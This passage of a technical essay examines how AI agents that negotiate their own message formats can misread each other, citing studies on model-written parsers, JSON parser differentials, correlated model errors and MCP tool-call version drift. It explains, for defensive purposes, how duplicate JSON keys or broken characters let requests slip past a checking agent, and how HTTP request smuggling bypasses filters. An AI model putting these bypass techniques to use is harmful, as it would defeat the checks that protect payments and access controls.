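These lines turn a missing field, a null, an error reply and the text "n/a" into 0. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner, which Parris built, flagged 263 suspicious exception-handling patterns in the AI files and 185 in the others, but these aren't confirmed bugs. Parris suggests that training may cause this, because human raters mark down a program that crashes more than one that returns a poor result, but the study doesn't test that explanation. The study also didn't match the files by purpose, and the two groups were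 about equal on several other checks, so the difference in exception handling is modest and only suggestive.

### 1,500 scripts for a signature format

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (Kozyreva and Hoque, 2026) gives the most detailed count of how often code runs well but departs from its specification. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a standard for digital signatures. Before signing a message, software hashes it and packs the hash into a block of bytes. The block consists of two fixed bytes, a run of padding, a zero byte, and a structure that names the hash algorithm and contains the hash.

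The whole block must be exactly as long as the signer's key, so the length of the padding depends on the length of everything else in the block. With a 256-byte key, 3 fixed bytes and a 51-byte final structure, the padding must be 256 − 3 − 51 = 202 bytes long.

Software that is too lenient about this layout may accept a forged signature. To test 48 implementations for such leniency, Kozyreva and Hoque needed messages that break the standard in controlled ways. They wrote the layout as a grammar with 20 rules and 8 constraints. A program then altered the grammar at random, for instance by deleting a field, swapping two values or reversing a constraint. For each of 1,500 altered grammars, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to write a Python script that generates messages following that grammar.

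Of the 1,500 scripts, 1,442 ran at the first attempt and another 55 ran after the model repaired them, which makes 99.8%. Only 262, or 17.5%, followed their grammar faithfully. Kozyreva and Hoque sorted the remaining scripts that ran into five types, which they call hallucinations:

| What the script did | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made the intended change but got the padding length wrong | 402 | 26.8% |
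| Ignored the change and produced standard messages | 17 | 1.1% |
| Followed part of a grammar that contradicted itself | 440 | 29.3% |
| Followed part of a consistent grammar, for no apparent reason | 270 | 18.0% |
| Produced random strings | 106 | 7.1% |

Nearly all of the faulty scripts produced messages of varying length, so they appeared to work. The method still reproduced 10 of 13 known kinds of violation in the libraries. Kozyreva and Hoque trace all three misses to scripts that departed from their grammar.

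The 17.5% figure is probably a poor guide to how models handle simple JSON formats. The largest group of failures involved contradictory grammars, which no script could have followed in full. Without those 440 scripts, the faithful share rises to about 25%. JSON has no padding or length fields to calculate, so if we also count the scripts whose only fault was the padding as successes, the share reaches about 63%. This adjustment is rough, but it shows how much the result depends on the task.

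The prompt also encouraged silent failure by telling the model to ignore constraints it couldn't enforce, avoid uncaught exceptions, and print simple random strings if anything went wrong. The 106 scripts that produced random strings were arguably following that last instruction. The study used only one small model.

One finding may carry over better to negotiated formats. When an alteration changed only a constraint in the grammar, the model ignored it in 8.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% overall. Kozyreva and Hoque think the model recognised the familiar standard and reproduced it from memory. The same could happen with a negotiated format that closely resembles a popular weather service's format but differs in one unit or field name.

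### Missing checks in existing code

Code that wasn't written by a model can also leave out branches. In *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) examined an existing parser for Bidirectional Forwarding Detection, a protocol that routers use to detect broken connections. The parser is part of FRRouting, an open-source package for network routing. A model helped check the code but didn't write it.

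The ParVal tool uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to isolate the parsing code and describe in a formal notation which messages it accepts. The model then describes the official standard in the same notation, and people compare the two descriptions. They found 36 discrepancies, two of which came from the model misreading the standard. Of the 34 real ones, 32 were faults in the parser and two were rules that the standard does not state explicitly.

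The 32 faults come from seven distinct bugs, five of them previously unknown. All five are missing checks on the format of an optional authentication section. So the parser handled the basic message but mishandled a part that many messages don't contain, much as Alice's function handles complete forecasts but mishandles incomplete ones. ParVal's numbers don't measure how often models make this mistake, because they come from one parser that a model didn't write.

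### Do newer models solve the problem?

GPT-5-nano is far from the best model available, and newer ones write much better code. No recent experiment seems to measure how often current models correctly implement a network protocol from its specification. The closest figures come from *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents built 165 command-line programs, such as text processors and file utilities, from specifications with a median length of about 5,600 words. The team had repeatedly revised the specifications to remove ambiguities and contradictions, so the remaining failures should be mostly coding errors rather than differences in interpretation.

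Programs by GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 92.7% of the reference tests, and those by Claude Opus 5 passed 91.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest average, at 65.4%. These averages don't measure how many programs were free of errors. The weather format is far simpler than any of these programs, so a strong model will probably handle all of the format's ordinary cases correctly.

Models are less certain to handle unusual cases correctly. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real software changes that had each introduced a defect that developers later found and fixed. They gave eleven models the original tasks without mentioning the defects. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and also avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%. Success rates were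 lower for defects that silently gave a wrong result (12.5%) than for those that raised an error (18.5%).

The original developers had missed all of these defects, so the sample is hard, and Opus 5's 24.5% success rate doesn't measure how often its code is sound in general. When Patel and colleagues described the defect, five of the models repaired it in 91.2% of cases on average, so their difficulty was mostly in thinking of the problem, not in writing the code. Asking Opus 5 to review its own work raised its success rate to 35.9%, but it also broke more of the original tasks.

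This suggests that the document for a negotiated format should include rules such as "a missing figure means unknown". A strong model that reads the rule will probably follow it. Without the rule, Alice's model would have to anticipate the missing field while writing the routine, even though the format's only example is complete.

Models are also weaker at checking code than at writing it. In the study by Egashira and colleagues, the best tests, written by Opus 5, caught only 55.5% of the planted faults. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents tended to write checks that matched an existing implementation rather than the specification. If Alice's model writes a test after writing `heavy_rain`, the test may well expect the function to return false when a figure is missing.

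Alice can't choose which model writes Bob's routine, either. Agents adopt routines to save money, so Bob's owner may choose a cheap model. The difference between 65% and 93% in the tests by Egashira and colleagues suggests how much that choice could matter. If Bob's routine replaces a missing figure with 0 before sending the reply, Alice receives a complete, normal-looking forecast, and even the corrected version of its function will report no heavy rain.

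## How can two working parsers disagree about the same message?

A parser is code that turns the text of a message into values a program can use. Before Alice's routine can compare 12 mm of rain with its threshold, a parser must find the `precipitation` field in Bob's reply and convert the characters "12" into a number. A parser differential is a message that two parsers of the same format read differently.

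Both parsers can pass all their own tests. A test compares one parser's output with what its programmer expects, and where a standard permits two behaviours, two programmers can expect different things. Many of the 60 divergences that SpecLens found between two 5G systems arose from similar freedom in the specifications. Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities* (early 2021) surveys 49 JSON parsers and lists many oddities that do no harm within a single parser, so nobody classifies them as vulnerabilities in it.

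No one seems to have looked for parser differentials in negotiated formats, so the evidence comes from JSON libraries, web servers and the software that handles agents' tool calls. Much of it should carry over, because Agora's wrapper and the weather format inside it are both JSON. Each weather message is therefore parsed as JSON twice.

### What the JSON standard leaves open

RFC 8259, which Bray edited as *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (2017), is the current JSON standard. It requires programs that write JSON to follow the grammar strictly. Parsers must accept everything that fits the grammar, but they may also accept text that doesn't. That leaves room for several disagreements:

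| Case | Example | Rule in RFC 8259 | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | `{"test": 1, "test": 2}` | names "SHOULD be unique"; otherwise behaviour is unpredictable | 1, 2, both or an error |
| Large integer | `9007199254740993` | parsers may limit precision | the exact number, or one less |
| Huge number | `1.0e4096` | parsers may limit range | infinity, null, 0 or the text "+Infinity" |
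| Not a number | `NaN` | invalid, but parsers may accept non-JSON forms | a special value or an error |
| Broken character | `"\ud888"` | the grammar permits it; behaviour is unpredictable | parsers may keep it or drop it |
| Trailing data | `{"test": 1}=` | invalid, but parsers may accept non-JSON forms | 1 or an error |

The large-integer problem comes from double precision, the usual way of storing numbers with a decimal point. It keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can store only even integers, and the odd number 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. Python's standard parser keeps such integers exactly, while JavaScript's converts every number to double precision. If the tour company sends the odd number as a booking reference and the counterpart's routine runs in JavaScript, the counterpart may cancel another customer's tour. I-JSON, a stricter version of JSON published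 by the RFC Editor, recommends sending such numbers as text.

NaN, short for "not a number", is a common way to mark a missing measurement. Python's standard library reads and writes it in JSON by default. If Bob's reply contains `"precipitation": NaN`, a JavaScript routine on Alice's side stops with an error. Alice's Python function `heavy_rain` accepts the value and sends no warning, because "NaN is greater than 10" is false in Python. The corrected version, which checks for a missing field, also sends no warning because the field is present.

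Text can also look identical on screen but be encoded differently. The "ö" in Malmö may be one character or an "o" followed by a separate mark for the dots. Bray recommends comparing names by their numeric codes, which makes parsers agree but treats the two spellings as different. A routine that first converts both to a common form treats them as the same. A request for Malmö might therefore succeed with one forecasting agent and fail with another.

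Broken characters can do more damage. In one of Bishop Fox's demonstrations, a service refused to give a user the role "superadmin" but allowed "superadmin" plus a broken character. A second service's parser dropped the broken character, read "superadmin" and granted access.

Parsers can disagree about trailing data. If a faulty routine sends two forecasts in one reply, such as `{"precipitation": 12}{"precipitation": 0}`, a strict parser rejects the text. A parser that stops at the end of the first object returns 12 mm to its caller without reporting the second forecast.

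### A payment with two amounts

Suppose the tour company uses two agents to pay suppliers. One checks each request against a limit of £500 and forwards it, and the other makes the payment. A coach firm's agent sends this request:

```
{"payee": "City Coaches", "amount": 90, "amount": 900}
```

The firm may send two amounts without intending any harm, for example if its code builds the message by joining pieces of text and adds a second amount when the booking changes from a minibus to several coaches.

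The checking agent's routine uses jsonparser, a fast Go library that returns the first value when a key is repeated. The agent reads £90, approves the request and forwards the original text. The paying agent's routine uses Python's standard parser, which keeps the last value, so that agent pays £900. RFC 8259 permits both readings. Both agents report success, and each one's log matches what it read.

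Bishop Fox built a working example of this with an online shop. The shop's cart service read a quantity of 1 and approved the order, but the payment service read −1 and subtracted the item's price. The customer received goods worth $700 for $300. Here the cart service read the last value and the payment service read the first, so neither arrangement is safe.

A schema doesn't catch the problem, because schema checkers work on the values that a parser returns, and by then one of the two amounts is usually gone. Agora's hash doesn't help either, since it only shows that both agents have the same protocol document.

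The checking agent could write a new message from the values it has read and forward that instead. This usually works, but some libraries in the survey undermine it. The C++ library rapidjson wrote both copies back out, and Java's json-iterator returned the first value when asked for the field but wrote out the second. Rejecting repeated names is safer. In Python it takes a few lines:

```python
def no_repeats(pairs):
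    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("repeated field")
    return dict(pairs)

request = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_repeats)
```

JSON's maintainers have known about the problem of repeated names for years. *JSON Lesson* (2013) explains that the three definitions of JSON then in use treated them differently: one didn't mention them, one discouraged them, and one kept the last value. Crockford, who wrote the first JSON RFC, thought it was too late for an outright ban. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), he proposed that parsers either reject repeated names or take the last value. RFC 8259 adopted neither rule and only describes what parsers do. I-JSON forbids repeated names, and a protocol document could require I-JSON in one sentence.

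Parsers in agent software also disagree about the same message. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) compared eleven parsers that handle tool calls. In 43 of the 55 possible pairs, the two parsers read at least one test message with a repeated field differently. They differed over which copy to use and which names count as the same field. In tests of value types, two software kits for MCP disagreed on 21 of the 22 messages that at least one of them accepted. The test messages targeted weak spots, so these figures don't measure how often parsers disagree in ordinary traffic.

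### Formal languages and smuggled requests

Research in language-theoretic security treats a message format as a formal language, a precisely defined set of valid texts. *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* (2013) summarises the basic idea. Parsing a message changes the receiver's internal state. If the format is ambiguous or underspecified, a sender can write a message that puts the receiver into a state its designers never intended. The remedy is to define the format precisely enough for the receiver to reject every malformed message.

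Checking whether two parsers accept the same texts is easier when the format is simple. For sufficiently complex languages, no general procedure can decide this. *CBCL* (2026) applies the idea of keeping formats simple to agents, letting them extend their message language at runtime while limiting its complexity. It also cites earlier parser differential attacks on X.509 certificates, which browsers use to verify a website's identity.

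A simple grammar isn't enough to make parsers agree. The JSON grammar in RFC 8259 accepts repeated names within an object, so a parser that follows it perfectly still needs a separate rule for which value to use.

HTTP request smuggling is a well-known attack based on a parser differential. Many websites have a front server that filters requests and a back server that answers them. The front server sends many users' requests over one connection, and the back server has to determine where each request ends. HTTP/1.1 marks this with either a header that gives the body's total length or a "chunked" encoding that splits the body into pieces with their own lengths. If a request uses both or contains a malformed length, the front server may parse it as one request and the back server as two, so the second request bypasses the filter.

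*The HTTP Garden* (2024) compared HTTP/1.1 implementations and found so many discrepancies that tracing them all to individual bugs wasn't feasible. It partly attributes them to the standard, whose grammar defines what a sender may produce but not what a receiver should accept. The weather document similarly describes correct requests and replies but not what to do with incorrect ones.

Programs that read other formats also disagree. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), earlier researchers found 497 discrepancies between assemblers, the programs that translate low-level code for processors. Web addresses have two competing standards, and many parsers try to follow both. Agora's parsers could therefore disagree too, because its messages include addresses for downloading protocol documents.

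### Should parsers tolerate errors?

The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol advised implementations to be conservative in what they send and "liberal" in what they receive, because people might interpret the specification differently. Many engineers credit this advice, known as the robustness principle, with much of the internet's success.

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that people have applied the robustness principle too broadly. They agree that software should survive bugs and attacks, but they object to silently accepting faulty messages or guessing what the sender meant, because the sender then never learns about the fault. Later programs have to accept the faulty messages too, and the fault becomes part of the protocol in practice.

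One of their examples concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty optional field. The standard allowed such messages, but clients had to put a non-empty field last to keep working with those servers.

In the weather format, Bob's routine might send precipitation as the text "12" instead of a number. If Alice's routine converts it to a number, the forecast arrives and nobody tells Bob about the mistake. Another agent that later adopts the document and follows it strictly can't use Bob's replies. If Alice's routine reports an error instead, Bob can fix his routine before anyone else depends on it.

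Tolerating invalid input can also create new disagreements between parsers, because they tolerate different things. JSON has no comments, but some parsers accept them. Bishop Fox gave two libraries a message in which a comment contained a second value for one field. Java's GSON skipped the comment and returned 1, while Ruby's simdjson returned 2.

Strictness can also cause problems. The original rules of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which large networks use to exchange routes, required a router to reset the whole session after one invalid update. Many implementations ignored this and discarded only the affected route. The standard later adopted a version of that practice, with exact rules for each kind of error. Thomson and Schinazi also accept that temporary tolerance may be necessary where people can't update software quickly. The board that published their document approved it broadly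 but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in every situation.

Even mature programs differ in how strictly they check messages. *CornerCase* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 implementations of five internet protocols with messages at the edge of what the standards allow and reported 42 anomalies, 26 of which developers have so far acknowledged as bugs. In one case, most mail servers refused a command to start a new message before the previous one was complete, but a server called Mailpit replied "Ok".

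The case for strict parsing seems stronger for negotiated formats than for the internet as a whole. Thomson and Schinazi concede that when nobody can change a specification, tolerance is the only way to handle different interpretations of it. Agora's documents can't change, since any edit produces a new hash, but Alice and Bob can replace theirs for a few cents. A strict parser also makes the routine fail visibly, so the agents can return to plain language. The case for strictness weakens if hundreds of agents adopt the same document, because they would all have to move to its replacement.

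### Do independently written parsers fail independently?

Running two parsers and trusting the result only if they agree can catch some misreadings, but not those that both parsers make in the same way.

Suppose each parser misreads a fraction *p* of unusual messages. If their errors are independent, both misread a given unusual message with probability *p*², which is one in 10,000 when *p* is 1%. If they always fail on the same messages, the probability is *p*, or one in 100, and the second parser catches none of the first one's errors. N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result, relies on errors being independent.

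Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

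Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute the first error to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry, rather than to the specification. They caution that the result might not extend to other programs.

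When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, they also found far more shared failures than there would be if the programs failed independently. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

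Voting still reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But much of this improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. At the 95th percentile, the number fell only from 429 to 419.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the benefit expected if failures were independent, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Failures were even more correlated on edge cases, where parsers tend to disagree.

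Models also share errors outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model. These results apply less directly to parsers than the coding studies do, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers.

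Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases between *p*² and *p*. When both error rates are *p*, the probability that both are wrong is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, with 0 for no correlation and 1 if they always fail together. For *p* = 1%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both parsers wrong | Exactly one wrong |
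|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.39% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes a joint error about 31 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. It also makes disagreements rarer, so Alice and Bob would have fewer failed exchanges, but a larger share of their remaining errors would go unnoticed. Suppose one model writes both parsers in JavaScript and sends booking references as numbers. Both parsers turn 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, so they agree on a reference that doesn't match the one in the tour company's records.

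Using different models may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That rate rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. Nogueira and colleagues found a clearer benefit for code, so a counterpart that uses a different model probably offers some protection.

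Agreement is still useful evidence. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write several programs for each task, then chose one from the largest group that behaved alike. This improved results for all four models they tested.

For JSON, whether two parsers disagree may depend more on the library than on the model that wrote the code. Models usually call an existing parser, and two Python routines that use the standard library treat NaN and repeated fields the same way, whichever models wrote them. A model's parsing mistakes matter more if the agents negotiate their own compact format, such as values separated by semicolons, and have to write the parser themselves.

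### When a model reads one side's messages

Alice and Bob can also disagree when Alice uses a routine and Bob's model reads each message, as Agora allows. No study seems to have measured how often this happens.

A routine that receives the payment request with two amounts always chooses the same one. A model reads both and might choose either, or ask the coach firm which is correct. Asking is best, but the model might not do it every time, so one successful trial doesn't guarantee that it will ask on the next request.

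The model may also read a message differently from a parser. JSON lets a writer replace a letter with a numeric code, so `\u0061mount` is another way to write `amount`. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, all the parsers decoded such codes identically, but components that read the raw text, such as filters for confidential data, interpreted it differently. A model also reads the raw text unless other software decodes it first, and it may not recognise the field. The model may handle large numbers better than a parser, because it can copy all 16 digits of a booking reference that a JavaScript routine would round.

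Models also tolerate many errors that a strict routine would reject. Suppose Alice's routine sends the date as "03/10/2026", although the protocol document requires YYYY-MM-DD. Bob's model correctly infers 3 October because the request concerns a tour in London, and it returns the forecast. Marro and colleagues expect an agent like Bob to write a routine once model calls become too expensive. That routine might reject the date or read it as 10 March, even though Alice's code and the document haven't changed.

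## What goes wrong when one agent changes and the other does not?

Bob's switch from its model to a stricter routine is an example of version drift, a mismatch that arises when one side's document, code or data changes and the other's does not. Alice and Bob's format may work for months until Bob's owner starts buying forecasts from a new supplier or Alice's owner moves to a newer model.

No one seems to have studied version drift in negotiated formats. Marro and colleagues expect Agora to handle changes in an agent's capabilities easily, but their demonstration includes no such change. The only direct evidence is Agora's specification and one observation from the 100-agent network. The indirect evidence comes from formats that people maintain and from the tools that agents call.

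### Backward and forward compatibility

A change to a format is backward compatible if updated code can still read messages from an old sender. It is forward compatible if old code can read messages from an updated sender. Agents with different owners need both, because either side may update first.

The table shows five possible changes to Bob's weather reply. In the middle column, only Bob has changed, so Alice still reads the old format. In the last column, only Alice has changed, so Bob still sends the old format.

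| Change to the reply | Old reader, new sender | New reader, old sender |
|---|---|---|
| New optional field `windSpeed` | Works, unless Alice's code rejects unknown fields | Works if Alice's code allows for the missing field |
| New condition "sleet" | Breaks, or silently gives no warning | Works |
| `precipitation` in centimetres instead of millimetres | Fails silently: 12 mm arrives as 1.2, so Alice sends no warning | Fails silently: Alice reads 2 mm as 2 cm and sends a false warning |
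| `precipitation` renamed `rainfall` | Breaks, or fails silently if Alice's code fills in 0 | The same |
| A missing `precipitation` means no rain instead of "unknown" | Breaks: Alice's code stops on dry days | Fails silently: Alice treats an unknown amount as no rain |

Only the change of unit fails silently in both directions however the code is written. Whether the new condition and the renamed field fail silently depends on how Alice's model wrote the routine. For example, the original `heavy_rain` function treats the renamed field as 0 mm, while the corrected version raises an error.

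An optional field is riskier in a request than in a reply. Suppose Alice adds an optional `hour` field to its request to get the 7 p.m. forecast. Bob's old routine ignores the field and returns the forecast for the whole day, which Alice mistakes for the evening forecast.

Google's Protocol Buffers is a system for defining message types and generating the code that reads and writes them. Its *Language Guide (proto 3)* sorts changes by whether old and new programs can still parse each other's messages. Adding a field is safe because old programs ignore fields they don't recognise. Giving an existing field a new number is unsafe because the binary messages identify fields by number.

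Some changes are safe only under certain conditions. If a sender moves from 32-bit to 64-bit integers, an old reader cuts off part of any number that doesn't fit. The guide recommends giving every program the new definition before any of them starts sending larger numbers. It advises against such changes in a format that other organisations use, because the publisher can't control when they update. A negotiated format usually has this problem from the start, because Alice and Bob could agree on a date for a change between themselves, but not with every agent that has since picked up their document.

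These rules apply to the binary messages, and according to the guide, the rules for JSON are different. JSON identifies fields by name, so renaming a field breaks old readers even if nothing else changes. Reusing an old name is also dangerous. If Bob drops `temperature` and a later version uses that name for the "feels like" temperature, old readers will accept the new number without an error. Buf's *Rules and categories*, the documentation for a tool that checks Protocol Buffers definitions for breaking changes, recommends reserving both the number and the name of a deleted field so that neither can be reused.

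"Safe" means only that the message still parses. Protocol Buffers classifies a new value such as "sleet" as safe but notes that it can break application code that lists every possible value. Avro, a data format from the Apache Software Foundation, originally treated an unknown value as an error. In *use default to allow old readers to specify default enum value*, a request on Avro's issue tracker, a user objected that nobody could add a value without breaking old readers. Since version 1.9.0, a reader's schema can specify a default to use instead, although another user later reported to Apache Avro that the software didn't follow the new rule.

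Choosing that default requires knowing something about how readers use it. If Alice warns customers when the condition is "rainy", she will warn them on a day of sleet if the default is "rainy" but not if it is "cloudy". Alice and Bob would have to choose the default before either of them had thought of sleet. No parsing rule catches the change from millimetres to centimetres, because the field keeps its name and type.

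### What Agora's hash fixes

If Alice and Bob write any of the five changes into their protocol document, the document gets a new hash. Every request includes the hash, so Bob can see which version Alice is using and keep a routine for each. If Bob no longer supports Alice's version, it can reply "rejected", and Alice at least learns that something is wrong. The agents can't be working from different texts under the same hash unless somebody has deliberately constructed two documents that share one.

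Apache Avro's *AVRO 1843* explains that a program has to read data with the writer's schema before converting the data to its own, so the writer's schema should be available alongside the data. Agora's requests carry similar information in a hash and a list of sources. Its replies have only a status and a body, so Bob can't label a reply as belonging to a newer version and has to answer in the version Alice asked for or refuse.

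But four other things can change while the hash stays the same:

- Alice's interpretation can change. Its model rewrites the routine and now takes "that day" to mean the day in UTC, where the old routine used local time.
- Bob's routine can change. A new version rounds precipitation to whole centimetres before converting it back to millimetres.
- Bob's model can change. If Bob handles requests with a model instead of a routine, the provider may replace the model without Bob's owner doing anything.
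- Bob's data source can change. The new supplier stores average temperatures, and the old one stored daily maximums.

In each case Bob finds the hash among its documents and reports success. Rerunning saved test messages after every change would catch some of these errors, but only if the agent that changed realises that the change matters. Bob's owner may see switching weather suppliers as a purchasing decision unrelated to message formats.

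The Agent Network Protocol has the same weakness. Its agents renegotiate when either side's requirements change, but a new supplier does not change the requirements, so it does not trigger a renegotiation.

### How does a document get replaced?

Agora's specification defines no way to mark a protocol document as retired or as a replacement for another. It does let one document refer to another by including the other's hash and at least one source in a preamble, but it leaves the best way of doing so to future work.

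A document identified by its hash can link to its predecessor but not to its successor. The successor's hash isn't known when the agents write the document, and adding it later would change the document's own hash. An agent that holds the old version therefore has to learn about the new one from another source.

Bob could announce the change in its published list of supported formats by removing the old weather document and adding the new one. But the list contains only hashes and download addresses, so Alice would have to fetch the documents and have its model work out which one is the replacement. Alice also has no reason to check the list while its requests still succeed. If Bob rejects a request, the reply includes no explanation, so Alice can't tell whether Bob has retired the format, lost its copy of the document, or can't use it for some other reason.

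Old documents can also keep spreading after the agents that wrote them have stopped using them. In the 100-agent demonstration, the shared databases passed documents to each other. If Alice and Bob replace their document because it lacks a time zone, those databases still hold the faulty version, and a new agent may adopt it.

### Similar formats in one network

Marro and colleagues observed that similar formats sometimes arose independently in their demonstration. The three databases were linked in a chain, so documents could pass between the first and third only through the second. After every ten queries, only one database shared its documents, so a new document could take a while to cross the network. In the meantime, other agents negotiated their own formats for the same task.

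Agents that preferred different formats could still communicate, because the sender picked one of the available formats. Marro and colleagues don't report how many near-duplicate formats appeared or whether any agent confused them.

The hash keeps two similar formats apart once an agent has chosen one, but the agent can still choose the wrong one. Two documents might both have the title "Weather Forecast Query Protocol" and the same five fields, with `temperature` as the daily maximum in one and the temperature at noon in the other. The demonstration let documents include a name and a short description so that agents could find suitable ones quickly. A model that chooses by name and description alone cannot tell these two apart.

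Near-duplicate formats also multiply the work each change requires. If five groups of customers use five slightly different weather formats, Bob has five routines that read the same database. When the new supplier's figures arrive in centimetres, Bob has to correct all five. If it misses one, the group using that format gets forecasts with a tenth of the correct rainfall.

### A valid call that changes its meaning

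The most detailed evidence of version drift in agent software comes from *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026), a study of tools that agents reach through MCP. The host, which is the program that runs the agent, shows the model each tool's name, description and input schema. The model writes a call containing the tool's name and arguments, and the host sends it to a server that carries it out.

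A tool call may be delayed because a person has to approve it or a connection drops, and an operator may replace the server's software in the meantime. An ordinary call doesn't identify the tool description the model saw or the version of the code it was meant for, so the same text can still be valid under the schema but do something different. Kim and Kang call this schema-epoch drift, where an epoch is a particular combination of tool description, code, and the settings or session the code runs in.

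Kim and Kang's main example is GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents create code repositories. In version 1.4, leaving out the optional field `private` creates a private repository. In version 1.3, it creates a public one. A model given the description from version 1.4 can correctly leave the field out, but if the call then reaches a server running version 1.3, the company's code becomes public. Kim and Kang confirmed both behaviours with the unmodified software, using a local recorder to avoid creating real repositories.

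The dangerous case here is a call written for the new version that reaches a server running the old one. This can happen when an operator rolls back an update, or during a gradual update, when some servers run each version. Kim and Kang put two old and two new GitHub servers behind a program that chose among them at random. Every call that a model wrote for the new version requested a public repository if it reached an old server. In a second set-up, they rolled all the servers back from version 1.4 to 1.3 while calls were waiting, and every waiting call requested a public repository. The address and the tool's name stayed the same throughout.

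They also tested how a commercial model and its host respond to an update announcement, using an invented tool with a harmless default recipient. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a call that left out the recipient. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and sent a notice that its tools had changed. In all 12 such calls, the host kept the old arguments, so the call took on the new default. Six control calls, with no change or a compatible one, kept their original meaning, and two under stricter rules stopped without doing anything. The experiment was designed to trigger the problem, so the result doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

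A careful host could notice the change in GitHub's server by comparing the tool descriptions. In three other cases the relevant description was identical before and after:

| Software | What changed | Result of the same call |
|---|---|---|
| Reference Git server | a security fix | the old version treated an argument as a command option and created a file; the new one refused |
| DBHub, a database tool | a security fix | the old version changed the database in read-only mode; the new one refused |
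| OpenClaw, an agent platform | the session that a reconnection led to | the call listed a task from another session instead of an empty list |

In the OpenClaw case, Kim and Kang attribute the difference to the session, not to a change in the code. This resembles the case where Bob changes suppliers, because the request and format are the same and only the data behind them differs.

### Would a hash have helped?

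Agora's hash, which identifies the document defining a message's format, supplies some of what an MCP call lacks. Suppose Alice used a negotiated format to create repositories, and its document said that a missing `private` field means private. A machine running old software wouldn't have a routine for that document, so it would have to download and follow the document or reject the request, rather than apply its old default.

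This protection depends on the document stating the default and on Bob's software using the hash to choose its routine. If the document says only that `private` is optional, Bob can change the default without changing the text, and the hash stays the same. The hash wouldn't help in the other three cases because the description didn't change.

So the mechanism that Kim and Kang found should carry over to negotiated formats, mainly where the cause lies in code or data. Their set-up had four servers, and "Bob" may also be several machines. During a gradual update, Alice might get forecasts in millimetres from one machine and in centimetres from the next. This failure would be intermittent, and so harder to trace than a permanent one.

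### Two remedies

Kim and Kang propose a remedy called formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the host records which version of the tool the model was shown. A gateway, a program between the host and the servers, later sends the call to that version for as long as it is available. The record can also name one successor, which the gateway uses only after the original version has retired completely. The host may name a successor only if it would do nothing with this particular call that the original approval doesn't cover. If neither version can be used, the call stops, and the model has to write a new one.

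The check on the successor uses its source code. For each tool, a person writes and reviews a profile that identifies the relevant code and its possible effects. A program then works out what a new release would do with a given call. Four profiles worked unchanged on 29 of 32 official releases. The other three were all DBHub releases in which the developers had rearranged the code, and the program referred these releases to a person.

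Kim and Kang compared the method with simpler policies on six approved calls to GitHub's version 1.4. Three calls included `private: true`, and three left the field out. They then retired version 1.4, which left only version 1.3:

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls with the field left out completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact version may run the call | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
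| No call may move to the other version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Every call may move to the other version | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
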